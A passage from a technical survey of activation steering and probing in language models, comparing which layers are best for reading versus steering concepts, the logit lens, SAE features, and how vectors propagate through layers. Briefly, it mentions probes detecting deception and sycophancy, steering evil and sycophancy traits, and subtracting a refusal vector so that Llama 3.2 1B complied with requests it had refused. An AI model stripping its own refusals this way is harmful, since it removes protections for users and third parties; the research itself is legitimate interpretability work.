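| MiniCPM-o | 0.24 | 0 | 10 | 19 |

These are weak tests of the formula because Wang and colleagues searched for the best thresholds separately in each model. A close fit is not surprising with two adjustable thresholds and one peak to match. A stronger test would be to choose the thresholds using some models and then predict the peak in a new one.

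No choice of thresholds could have fixed the nine-layer error in MiniCPM-o, because the formula can never put the steering peak later than the probe peak. Past the probe peak, the first factor can't exceed its value there, and the second keeps falling. MiniCPM-o's probe peaked at layer 10, and the fit predicted that layer, the closest it could get to the measured steering peak at layer 19. Wang and colleagues suggest that a third factor, specific to each model, sets the earliest layer where steering can work. The measured peak may instead be wrong, given the null result for joy.

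The study found that in Qwen2.5-Omni, the layer where the probe was most accurate was a poor place to steer joy. In Phi-4, probe accuracy and steering effect peaked ten layers apart. These results do not establish one range of layers that works for steering in all models, or show that probe accuracy is useless for choosing a layer.

### Probes and steering in text models

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured probing and steering at ten depths in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They steered with mean-difference vectors, using the same relative strength at every layer of a given model. Their probe score is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

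These are some of the results for Llama. The truthfulness effect is the change in the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the best wrong one, and the sentiment effect is the change in the log-odds of positive words over negative ones:

| Layer | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
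| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

The effect of steering truthfulness almost disappeared in the later layers, while the probe remained accurate. The same happened in Gemma, and the effect also fell steeply in Qwen. Sentiment steering stayed strong to the deepest layer tested in Llama and Qwen, so steering can still work in late layers.

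The way Sadeghi and Becker scored sentiment may explain part of this. They gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and compared the probabilities of words such as "great" and "terrible". A vector in a late layer can raise the probability of "great" directly. The truthfulness score covers whole answers, which have no small set of words in common.

For truthfulness, steering at the layer with the best probe gives 73% of the largest measured effect in Llama, 94% in Qwen and 68% in Gemma. For sentiment, it gives 75% to 77% in all three models. But probe scores differ so little from a relative depth of about 0.4 onwards that a slightly different dataset could move the highest score to a layer where truthfulness steering hardly works.

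*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme case of a flat probe curve. In Chameleon-7B, a multimodal model, a probe was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers, but the effect of intervening was concentrated at layer 5, so the probe could not have helped to find that layer.

Hundia and colleagues had more success choosing a layer by how well it separates the positive and negative examples along the steering vector. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the best separation gave a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer for steering. For open-ended answers, the figure was 89% with vectors averaged over the whole response, but only 33% with vectors taken from its last token. Readability can therefore help in choosing a layer, but how much it helps depends on how the experimenter builds the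 vector.

Reading and steering results can also agree well across concepts. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly emotion vectors were active in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read about different activities. Some vectors, such as "blissful", were more active for activities the model preferred, and others, such as "hostile", for ones it tended to reject. Across 35 emotions, the strength of this relationship had a correlation of 0.85 with how far steering with the vector shifted the model's preferences. This result helps in choosing which vector to use, but it does not compare layers.

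Bajwa and Poesio compared the best layer for detecting three behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B with the best block of five layers for steering them:

| Behaviour | Best detection layer | Best steering block |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 |
| Recognising high stakes | 20 | 6–10 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 |

Deception is the only concept for which detection and steering work best at the same layer. This match depends partly on how Bajwa and Poesio broke ties, because the deception probe was nearly perfect from layer 11 to layer 20 and they chose the earliest layer with the highest score.

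Their way of measuring steering also favours early layers. They added the vector only to the tokens of a transcript, then asked the model whether the transcript showed the behaviour, so attention in later layers had to carry the change from the transcript to the answer. In most tests on new kinds of data, steering these blocks shifted the model's yes-or-no judgement but had little effect on the behaviour in its own replies. Scoring the replies in the layer sweep might have led to a different choice of layers.

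### Why a model may not use readable information

Information that a probe can read affects the output only if later parts of the network use it from the same tokens. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) tested this in a 12-layer image model trained to count black squares and rectangles. They copied a token's activations from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the model's count changed. They also trained probes to read the count from the same kinds of token.

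In the final layers, probes could read the total count from the tokens of individual objects with over 90% accuracy. Replacing those tokens had no effect, because the model takes its answer from a separate summary token that had already received the count information. In the middle layers, probes read the total poorly from the object tokens, yet copying a token from an image with two objects into an image with one could change the model's answer from 1 to 2.

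Probes could also read the count from the summary token by the middle layers, but replacing the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still adding new information to the token, which would weaken the effect of an earlier edit. The model is small and the task is artificial, but language models also rely on attention to bring information to the token where they produce the answer.

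A probe may also read a concept along a direction that works poorly for changing it. Suppose the first entry of an activation is the concept plus unrelated noise, and the second entry is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second entry from the first removes the noise, so the best probe direction is (1, −1). The mean difference between examples with and without the concept is (1, 0), because the noise averages out. If later layers use only the first entry, the part of (1, −1) that changes the second entry has no effect.

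Sadeghi and Becker found this pattern in real models. They tested directions between a probe that corrects for such noise and the plain mean difference. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the best directions for steering were at least as close to the mean difference as the best directions for probing were. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect when both disturbed unrelated text equally. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the mean difference. Wang and colleagues also used different directions for probing and steering, so part of the gap between their curves may come from the difference in directions rather than from the layers.

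SAE features show a similar mismatch. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true/false probe into features and removed some of them from the model. Removing features chosen partly for how active they were changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as removing those most aligned with the probe.

Some reported gaps between reading and steering may come from weak probes. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed a probe's direction from each of three models and counted how often the models still flipped their answers. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 made no difference, although the first score was clearly better than chance. Removing a direction with a score of 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but a probe that barely beats chance is poor evidence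 that the model uses the information the probe detects.

A steering vector can change later probes' predictions without improving the model's output. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) tried to use steering to reduce speech-recognition errors for groups of speakers with higher error rates. In one test on Wav2Vec2, they steered at layer 4, and the next layer's probe classified 99.87% of male speakers' recordings as female, up from 8% without steering. The word error rate rose slightly, from 36.76% to 36.88%. The final layer's probe classified about 40% of these recordings as female with or without steering.

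Probes were also more useful for choosing a layer in some of their models than in others. For speaker sex in Whisper, probe accuracy did not correlate with the benefit of steering. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 9 and the benefit of steering at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, and probe accuracy peaked at layer 13, one layer after the benefit of steering. None of the 22 settings that Bourrel and colleagues retested reduced the error rate by as much as one percentage point, so the exact steering peaks are uncertain.

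## Steering single-word answers and the logit lens

Unlike a trained probe, the logit lens can only read a concept along directions that the model's own output uses. Billa used the logit lens to predict where steering would work when the goal is a particular next word, such as "Paris". The best layers were near the end of the network, later than those for most behaviours and for emotion.

### The Linear Accessibility Profile

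Billa calls the method the Linear Accessibility Profile. Its main measure is the share of prompts for which the logit lens at layer L already ranks the right answer first:

A_lin(L) = (prompts whose top word at layer L is the right answer) / (all prompts)

If the lens at layer 22 ranks the right country first for 30 of 100 prompts like "Paris is the capital of", A_lin is 0.30. Random guessing would score almost zero, because Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens.

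A second measure tests whether a layer contains the answer in a form the unembedding cannot decode. At each layer, Billa trained a small nonlinear network to correct the activation before it goes through the unembedding. The accuracy with this correction is A_mlp, and the probe gap is A_mlp − A_lin. A large gap is meant to show that the layer contains the answer in such a form.

### Late layers in Gemma 2 2B

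The main tests used five types of prompt on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. For each type, Billa chose one target word. The steering vector at each layer was the mean activation for prompts with that answer minus the mean for prompts with other answers. Billa added this vector to the activations for the other prompts and measured how much the target's probability rose.

| Prompt type | Target | A_lin first above 0.1 | Highest A_lin | Best steering layer | Rise in probability |
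|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | "November" | Layer 19 | 0.71 (layer 24) | 24 | 0.350 |
| Word transformations | "thin" | Layer 18 | 0.51 (layer 24) | 23 | 0.244 |
| Analogies | "dark" | Layer 17 | 0.45 (layer 24) | 24 | 0.149 |
| Arithmetic | "9" | Layer 21 | 0.69 (layer 23) | 23 | 0.130 |
| Geography | "Spanish" | Layer 22 | 0.28 (layer 25) | 22 | 0.084 |

A_lin was zero up to layer 15 for all five types and rose mostly between layers 18 and 24. The steering effect followed the same pattern. In a separate comparison, steering at layer 13 raised the target's probability by 0.006 for arithmetic and by 0.000 for the other four types. Across the 26 layers, the rank correlation between A_lin and the steering effect was between 0.72 and 0.87.

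The two highest correlations are the least reliable, because Billa built the "thin" vector from only four prompts with that answer and the "dark" vector from only three. The other three prompt types, which have more data, gave correlations of 0.66 to 0.93 across Gemma, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

Any two quantities that rise towards the end of the network will correlate, so Billa also controlled for depth. The pooled correlation fell from 0.78 to 0.51, and for geography alone it was no longer statistically clear. This control removes only a linear trend, but both A_lin and the steering effect stay near zero for most of the network and then jump, so depth may still explain part of the remaining correlation.

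The lens worked very well for choosing a layer. After Billa excluded the last layer, steering at the layer with the highest A_lin gave at least 99.6% of the best possible effect for every prompt type. With the last layer included, the highest A_lin for geography would have been at layer 25, where steering had almost no effect. But always steering at layer 24 would have given 79% to 100% of the best effect, so in this model the lens was only a little better than a fixed late layer.

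Billa also tried the tuned lens, which adds a learned correction at each layer and can usually detect answers earlier. Using it to select the steering layer gave worse layers for four of the five types. Steering at the selected layer produced only 8% of the best effect for analogies and slightly lowered the target's probability for arithmetic.

### Whether the middle layers had a fair test

Billa used the raw mean difference at each layer and does not report matching the vectors' relative strength across layers. Before the model has computed an answer, its activations on prompts that lead to "9" may differ little from those on other prompts, which would make the vector short as well as uninformative. A larger coefficient at layer 13 might have had some effect.

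Strength is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though. Wu, Zhao and Chen did match relative strength, and their vectors for words such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" also worked best in late layers.

Billa's demonstration with full sentences has the same limitation. Adding a London-to-Paris vector at layer 22 of Gemma changed the continuation of "Big Ben is located in" to "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at layer 13 did not change the text. In OLMo 2 1B, a 16-layer model from the Allen Institute for AI, the vector worked at layer 13 and had no effect at layer 8.

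### Predicting which concepts can be steered

A_lin may also help predict whether a concept can be steered at any layer. The original prompt types were too different for this comparison, and the correlation across them was only 0.18. Billa therefore wrote 25 new sets of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". Most sets had about 88 prompts per answer.

Across the 24 sets with usable results, the highest A_lin at any layer correlated strongly with the largest steering effect, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Gemma, the continent set had a highest A_lin of 0.41 and a steering effect of 0.198, while "ancient" and "modern" had zero for both.

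Much of this correlation comes from pairs of near-zero values. Among sets with A_lin above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. These figures are based on only 9 to 14 sets per model.

The vectors also varied in length. In Gemma, the continent vector had a length of 112.5, the vector for odd and even numbers 13.9, and the one for "natural" and "artificial" only 2.4. Some concepts may have seemed impossible to steer because their vectors were too short. The odd/even vector probably had a second problem, since projecting it through the unembedding ranked the target word below 13,000th.

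### The output-alignment argument

Billa explains the link between the lens and steering with an approximation. Let C be the final rescaling step followed by the unembedding, so that C(h) gives the word scores for an activation h. Then, for a steering vector d,

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Adding the vector changes the scores by roughly C(d), so steering should work if C(d) gives the target word a high score. Where A_lin is high, activations already point towards the right words, so the difference between two groups of activations probably does too.

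Suppose the residual stream has three entries. The unembedding uses the first as the score for "Paris" and the second as the score for "London", and it ignores the third. A prompt about England gives h = (1, 3, 0), so "Paris" has a probability of 12%. Adding (2, −1, 0) gives (3, 2, 0) and raises the probability of "Paris" to 73%. Adding (0, 0, 3) instead gives (1, 3, 3) and leaves the probability at 12%, even though this vector is longer.

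That is correct if the unembedding comes next. But suppose a later layer adds the third entry to the first. The stream becomes (4, 3, 3), and the probability of "Paris" is again 73%. The approximation leaves out this indirect effect. It should be fairly accurate near the end of the network, where few layers remain, but it can't show that a vector added at a middle layer will fail.

The data only partly support the argument. In three models, the score that C(d) gave the target word correlated with the steering effect at 0.73 to 0.84, slightly less than A_lin did. If alignment were the whole explanation, that score should predict the effect at least as well as A_lin, because it measures alignment directly. A_lin may do better because it also reflects whether the model gets the answer right. For sequences, the lens at its best layer was right on 91% of the prompts that Gemma completed correctly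 and on none of those that Gemma got wrong.

A vector can be useful without pointing mainly at the target word. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors for switching a model's choice of tool with the output directions of the tools' names. The weakest alignment had a cosine of only about 0.06, though this was 4.3 times the largest random baseline.

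### Three regimes

Billa combines the two accuracy measures into three cases:

- When A_mlp is low, the layer does not yet represent the answer, and no steering method should work there.
- When A_mlp is high but A_lin is low, the layer represents the answer in a form the unembedding cannot read. Mean-difference vectors should fail, but other methods, such as SAE features, might work.
- When A_lin is high, mean-difference vectors should work.

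The last case has good support for single words. The other two are less certain because they assume the nonlinear probe finds information already in the layer. On geography, the best probe was right on every test prompt, although Gemma answered only 60% correctly, so the probe had probably learned part of the task during training. It also scored above 50% on sequences at layer 1, where it could simply have learned that "Wednesday" leads to "Thursday".

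*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows that such a probe can be misleading. For questions about the colours of objects, a nonlinear probe ranked the right answer in its top ten for 82% to 88% of prompts. A control probe, trained with the colours randomly reassigned among the objects, did at least as well. There are so few common colours that a probe can score well without using the prompt.

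Billa also places all five prompt types in the second case at layer 15, with an A_mlp above 0.7. The study's figures contradict this for word transformations and analogies, where A_mlp did not pass 0.5 until layers 19 and 20. Those answers may not have existed yet at the middle layers.

The thresholds may not carry over to other tasks. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) adapts the profile to explain why steering failed to correct a model's answers to medical questions. It treats a logit-lens score of about 0.59 as low, whereas Billa suggests that steering is likely to work when A_lin exceeds 0.1.

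### Vectors for tasks

A vector can represent a task, such as naming a country's capital, instead of a single answer. The right word then depends on the prompt, so a vector that only raised the score of "Paris" would work only for France.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the function vectors that Da Silva and colleagues later tested more widely. With no worked examples in the prompt, adding them at layer 9 of the 28-layer model GPT-J raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding them at late layers had a much smaller effect. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vectors trigger computation in later layers, which work out the answer for each prompt.

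They also tested whether a function vector's projection onto the vocabulary explains its effect. For each task, they constructed a new vector whose projection had the same top 100 words with nearly the same probabilities. On antonyms, the original vector reached 48.2% accuracy and the new one only 4.8%. On capitals, the original reached 83.2% and the new one 58.1%, perhaps because making city names more likely is already a large part of that task. Two vectors with similar projections can have very different effects when many layers remain after the one where they are added.

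Nadaf found the same preference for earlier layers with mean-difference vectors, calculated as the average activation for prompts with worked examples minus the average for prompts without them. The study searched over layers and steering strengths for 12 tasks and six models. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the best layer averaged 6.5 for capitals and 11 for antonyms. If the answers became readable through the logit lens at all, they usually did so only from about layer 22 onwards.

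Nadaf also makes the stronger claim that steering can succeed when the answer does not show up in the lens at any layer. In the most striking example, steering Llama at layer 4 gave the right capital 88% of the time, but the right word was among the lens's top ten for at most 5.6% of unsteered prompts. After steering, this figure rose only to 7.8%.

That result is hard to accept as it stands. At the end of the network, the logit lens gives the model's actual next-token scores, so the right capital should be near the top when the model names it. But Nadaf counted an answer as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in five generated tokens, and used the lens to check only the first. The capital may often have come later. This problem does not affect the finding that steering worked best in early layers, because that finding depends only on the model's answers.

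### Input and output features

SAE features let researchers test separately whether a direction responds to a word in the prompt and whether it makes the model produce that word. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, did this with 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They first applied the logit lens to each feature's direction and listed its top 20 words.

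The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that also appear in this list. For the output score, they greatly amplified the feature while the model read "In my experience," and looked at the listed word that the model then ranked highest:

output score = [(1 − r/V) × p] with the feature amplified − [(1 − r/V) × p] without it

Here r is the word's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The score is close to 1 if the feature makes one of its own words almost certain to come next.

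In the first half of both models, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in between scored low on both. One feature at layer 8 responded to the word "primary". Strong steering with it produced "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 had no input score but an output score of 0.81 for words like "hair", and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a sensible sentence about a girl's hair.

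Features with high output scores also steered better. Across all layers, generated texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 words from a feature's list. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised this average to 1.1 to 1.4. Without this filter, late layers alone averaged about 0.8, so depth explains only part of the gain.

This test favours late layers by design, because the same list of words defines both the output score and success. A feature that made the text more polite without using any of its 20 words would fail both tests. Arad and colleagues therefore also tested the features on AxBench:

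| Features used in Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They report a two- to threefold improvement, but this compares their filtered results with the lower scores Wu and colleagues published. Compared with their unfiltered results, scores rose 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. AxBench also links each concept to one feature, so removing a feature removes its concept and may leave an easier set of concepts. With the filter, steering worked better at layer 20 than at layer 31, even though high output scores are more common in late layers.

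The usual way of ranking features also doesn't always pick the best ones for steering. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), replacing some top-ranked features with randomly chosen lower-ranked ones sometimes improved steering. A layer where steering works well can therefore appear ineffective if the experimenter picks the wrong features from it.

### Why the best layers differ

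In Billa's experiments, steering worked best at relative depths of 0.88 to 0.96, where the logit lens can usually already read the answer. Wang and colleagues found that emotion steering in Qwen2.5-Omni worked best before the emotion word became readable, and most behaviour vectors work best near the middle of the model. Several differences between the experiments could explain why the best layers differ.

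One difference between the studies is the length of the output they score. Billa's main score is the probability of a single word, which a late vector can raise directly. Wang and colleagues let the model write up to 80 tokens and scored the whole reply, so raising the probability of the same few words at every step would help less.

AxBench allows a rough comparison with Billa's results within one model family. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, AxBench's mean-difference vectors scored higher at layer 10 than at layer 20 on responses of up to 128 tokens. In the base version, Billa's vectors had no effect at layer 13. However, AxBench also tuned the strength for each concept, which Billa did not, and the two studies used different concepts.

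What the vector represents probably matters more than output length, which can't be the only reason because function vectors also produce short answers but work best in early or middle layers. A "Paris" vector already contains the answer and needs little further processing, while a vector for naming capitals needs later layers to find the right city. Behaviours such as corrigibility are more like naming capitals, since the words that express them depend on the question. This would explain why steering them works near the middle even in multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter.

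Sadeghi and Becker could steer sentiment in late layers, but mostly could not steer truthfulness there. This difference fits both explanations, because the measure changed along with the concept.

The studies also differ in that Billa's single-word study used the lens to look for the exact word the model should output next, while Wang and colleagues' emotion study used it to look for the name of the emotion. A cheerful reply may never contain the word "joy", so the layer where that word becomes readable is not necessarily where the cheerful tone is determined. The contrast between steering before and after the word becomes readable may therefore be smaller than it seems.

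Late steering can still work in longer text. Billa also subtracted a refusal vector in the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Steering had a strong effect from layer 8 to the end, and at layer 13 the model complied with requests it had refused. Refusal has no single right word, so Billa replaced A_lin with a measure of how well the vector separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. The logit-lens measure remains untested for such behaviours.

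A cleaner test would add a "Paris" vector and a capital-naming vector at every layer of the same model, at matched relative strength, and score both the next word and a longer reply. If the "Paris" vector still had its strongest effect at late layers on longer replies, the type of vector would matter more than the length of the output. Until that is tested, the logit lens is a reasonable way to choose a layer when the target is one known word, but it may suggest too late a layer for a task or a behaviour.

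## What happens to a steering vector after it is added

A layer sweep compares the model's output with and without steering, but doesn't examine the activations in between. To see why one layer works better than another, researchers can run the model on the same text with and without the vector and subtract the activations at each layer from the edit onward. At the edited layer, the difference is the steering vector. Later layers can change its direction, spread it to other tokens, strengthen it or remove it.

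### One trained vector per layer

Sinii and colleagues trained a separate vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (32 layers), to reduce the risk that a layer would look weak because of a poor vector. In each run, they kept the model's weights fixed and trained one vector, initialized to zeros, that was added to the output of one layer.

The model wrote 16 answers to each mathematics problem, and a program checked the results. Training then followed the gradient

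∇J = E[ (r − b) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the steered model writes answer y to problem x, r is the reward for that answer and b is the average reward over all 16. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. Then b is 0.25, so each right answer has a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The vector moves in the direction that makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so.

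The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks. "Sampled" means the model drew each token from its predicted probabilities, and "greedy" means it always took the most probable token.

| Steering | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| First layer | 35.1 | 37.4 | 21.0 | 23.6 |
| Best single layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 43.9 (layer 15) | 24.7 (layer 9) | 26.6 (layer 10) |
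| Next-to-last layer | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| All layers | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

Adding a vector improved accuracy at most layers. With sampled answers, the vector at Qwen's first layer closed about 70% of the gap between the unsteered model and full fine-tuning, and the vector at its best layer, layer 16 (relative depth 0.59), closed 87%. In Llama, the vector at the first layer closed 63%, and the vector at the best layer, layer 9 (relative depth 0.29), closed 88%. Accuracy depended much less on the layer than it does in most CAA sweeps.

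Some of the gain comes from making the model less random. Unsteered Llama scores 11.7% with sampling but 21.5% with greedy decoding, and many single-layer vectors raise its sampling score to only 21% or 22%. The greedy results are a better test of whether a vector improves reasoning. With greedy decoding, steering adds at most 5 points to Llama's score, and nothing at the last layer. Differences of a point or two between neighbouring layers may be noise, since three of the six benchmarks are small.

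Vectors at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen reached about 21% with sampling, compared with 35.5% at layer 22 and 38.2% at layer 25. The researchers trained more vectors at points between these layers and found that the loss occurs at the rescaling step at the start of layer 25. A vector added just after that step did about as well as one at layer 25. A single component can therefore cause a sharp dip in results across layers, regardless of what the model represents at that depth.

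Sinii and colleagues did not test mean-difference vectors, so their study cannot show how much the training helps at a given layer. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, made that comparison for three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They trained vectors on replies that the model had written when instructed to show the trait. One kind of training made these replies more probable, and the other made the model's activations resemble those under the instruction. The table shows the average trait score out of 100, with the coefficient set so that coherence was 80 out of 100:

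| Model | Mean difference | Trained on replies | Trained on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8 | 87.7 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 |

In Qwen, the mean difference was slightly ahead. When outputs had to be as coherent as those from prompting, it fell behind there too, scoring 34.8 against 52.3 and 50.5.

On AxBench, vectors trained on replies scored 0.504 at layer 20 of the smaller Gemma model, while mean-difference vectors scored 0.178 at the same layer. The 0.504 is also well above the 0.297 that mean-difference vectors scored at layer 10, though that score comes from a different list of concepts. So part of layer 20's apparent weakness came from using mean-difference vectors.

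### How the change drifts

Since many layers work about equally well, an early vector might simply turn into the vector that works at a later layer. To test this, Sinii and colleagues calculated two cosine similarities, which are 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. The first compares the change at each token with the average change over the dataset, and so measures how far the tokens agree. The second compares the change at each token with the vector that training had found for that later layer. These are the results for the vector added at Qwen's first layer, layer 0:

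| Measured at layer | Agreement between tokens | Similarity to that layer's own vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 25 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 27 | 0.57 | 0.12 |

A steering vector initially changes the activations in the same way at every token. In later layers, the change depends increasingly on the context, though it remains partly similar across tokens. It also soon hardly resembles the vectors trained for those layers. Adding a vector at layer 14 produces a change with a similarity of 0.53 to the vector trained for layer 15, but only 0.13 to the one for layer 19. This drop is partly because the change differs between tokens. Averaging the change over tokens raises its similarity at layer 19 to about 0.2, which is still weak.

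Two vectors at right angles could still have the same effect. Sinii and colleagues checked this by training extra vectors at layers 14 and 15, each forced to be at right angles to those trained before it. Each new vector did worse than the last, so directions within a layer are not interchangeable. They conclude that steering at different layers relies on different mechanisms. This is likely, but the test compares only fixed vectors. The change that a vector added at an early layer causes in later layers varies from token to token, and it may have effects that no fixed vector can produce.

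Steering at different layers also has similar effects at the final layer. The average changes there from steering at layers 0 to 26 have similarities of at least 0.75 to one another, while the change from the last-layer vector has a similarity of about 0.21 to the rest. Training rewarded all the vectors for the same thing, so it makes sense that they shift the word scores in similar ways.

Llama showed the same drift, except that agreement between tokens was lowest in the middle layers and then recovered. For its layer 0 vector, agreement fell to 0.24 at layer 11 and rose to 0.57 by the final layer. Cosines don't measure length, so none of these figures show whether the change grows as fast as the residual stream.

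### The last two layers

Qwen's last-layer vector acts directly on the word scores. Under the logit lens, the closest word to it was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. Although the vector was added at every token, it changed the probabilities most at the first word of the answer.

Under the softmax function, the effect of raising a word's score depends on how probable the word already was. An increase of 2 lifts a word's probability from 20% to 65%, but lifts a less likely word's only from 0.1% to 0.7%. "To" is one of many plausible first words of an answer but is unlikely in the middle of an equation, so the vector raises its probability much more at the start. Adding "To" to the prompt, with no vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, or about 75% of the vector's gain. Answers that start with "To" probably tend to continue with a worked solution.

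The pattern was weaker in Llama, whose last-layer vector was closest to "final" and "Step", with cosine similarities of only 0.12 and 0.11. With greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than adding the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector also disturbs later steps because it is still added after the first word.

A vector added at the next-to-last layer passes through only one more layer, so its path is fairly easy to trace. Another vector was trained for a position inside that final layer, between attention and the MLP. In Qwen, it scored 38.8%, slightly more than the next-to-last-layer vector's 36.9%, so the final layer's attention was not needed. The last-layer vector, added after the MLP, scored 29.4%, so the MLP seems to account for about 9 points. In Llama, the corresponding scores were 19.9%, 20.1% and 14.7%.

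There is a simple reason why attention may matter so little. It takes a weighted average over tokens, with weights that add up to 1. If two tokens a and b have weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and both carry the same extra vector s, the result is

0.7(a + s) + 0.3(b + s) = 0.7a + 0.3b + s

The added vector passes through attention in full, whatever the attention weights are, so training could equally add a fixed vector after attention. This argument assumes that steering does not change the weights, and it ignores the rescaling step. In experiments on Qwen, adding the vector only to the parts of attention that set the weights had little effect, which supports the first assumption. The argument fails when only some tokens, such as the image tokens, receive the vector, because the effect on a later token then depends on its attention weights on those tokens.

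Besides favouring "To", the next-to-last vector in Qwen made the model more likely to write "calculations" in place of "solution", and to start a new line or a comment in Python code. Sinii and colleagues think this may discourage the model from finishing too early. They leave open how the middle-layer vectors work, since these pass through many more components.

### Edits that fade

In *Stories in Space*, edits to a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B faded, but edits to layers 7 to 14 together lasted. The study attributes this difference to self-repair, in which later layers bring the output back towards what it would have been without the edit.

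Suppose a steering vector adds 2 to one entry of the residual stream, and a later attention head normally writes 0.5 there. If the higher value causes the head to write −1.3 instead, its contribution changes by −1.8, leaving only 0.2 of the added 2. Elhage and colleagues describe heads in small models that seem to erase information, and these heads could work in this way.

The study tracked the edit with a probe at each layer, but the probe readings could fall for reasons other than self-repair. The residual stream grows across layers, so a change of fixed length becomes smaller relative to it. The layers may also rotate the change, as they did in Qwen, so that later probes miss it even though it is still there. Showing self-repair directly would require measuring what each later component writes along the steering direction, with and without the edit.

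The type of vector also matters. The edits that faded used a probe's weights as the steering vector. Mean-difference vectors worked at a single layer of the same model, so a single-layer edit does not always fade. But their largest effect was smaller than that of the probe vectors at several layers. Probe weights may be a poor choice because they can include parts that cancel noise and that later layers do not use.

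Steering eight layers instead of one also increased the total strength of the steering and moved the last edit from layer 8 to layer 14. The effect of a stronger edit at layer 8, or of a single edit at layer 14, might therefore have lasted too. The plots of fading and persistence cover only steering towards happiness, so they show one possible example of self-repair but are not yet evidence that it is common.

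### How later layers reshape a crude push

Heyman and Vandeputte found that later layers can make a steering vector's effect more natural. They treat an instruction in the prompt as a kind of steering. Its effect at a given layer, Δ_prompt, is the difference between the activations with and without the instruction, for the same reply. They then measured how closely the effect of a vector, Δ_vector, matches it:

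error = ‖Δ_prompt − Δ_vector‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖

The error is 0 if the vector has exactly the same effect as the instruction, and 1 if there is no steering. When sycophancy vectors were added at layer 16 of Llama 3.2 3B, the error jumped above 1 at that layer and then dropped below 1 in later layers. The trends were similar for other traits and models.

Heyman and Vandeputte say that the model partly reverts to its default behaviour. This differs from removing the vector, which would bring the error back to 1. An error below 1 means that the steered activations are closer than the unsteered ones to those of a prompted model.

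The effect also became less uniform across tokens. An instruction to be sycophantic changes some tokens far more than others, especially at the ends of sentences and at points where the reply could become more or less flattering. The fixed vector changed every token equally at layer 16, but by layer 26 its effect had started to vary across tokens in the same way.

### Vectors for one layer and for all layers

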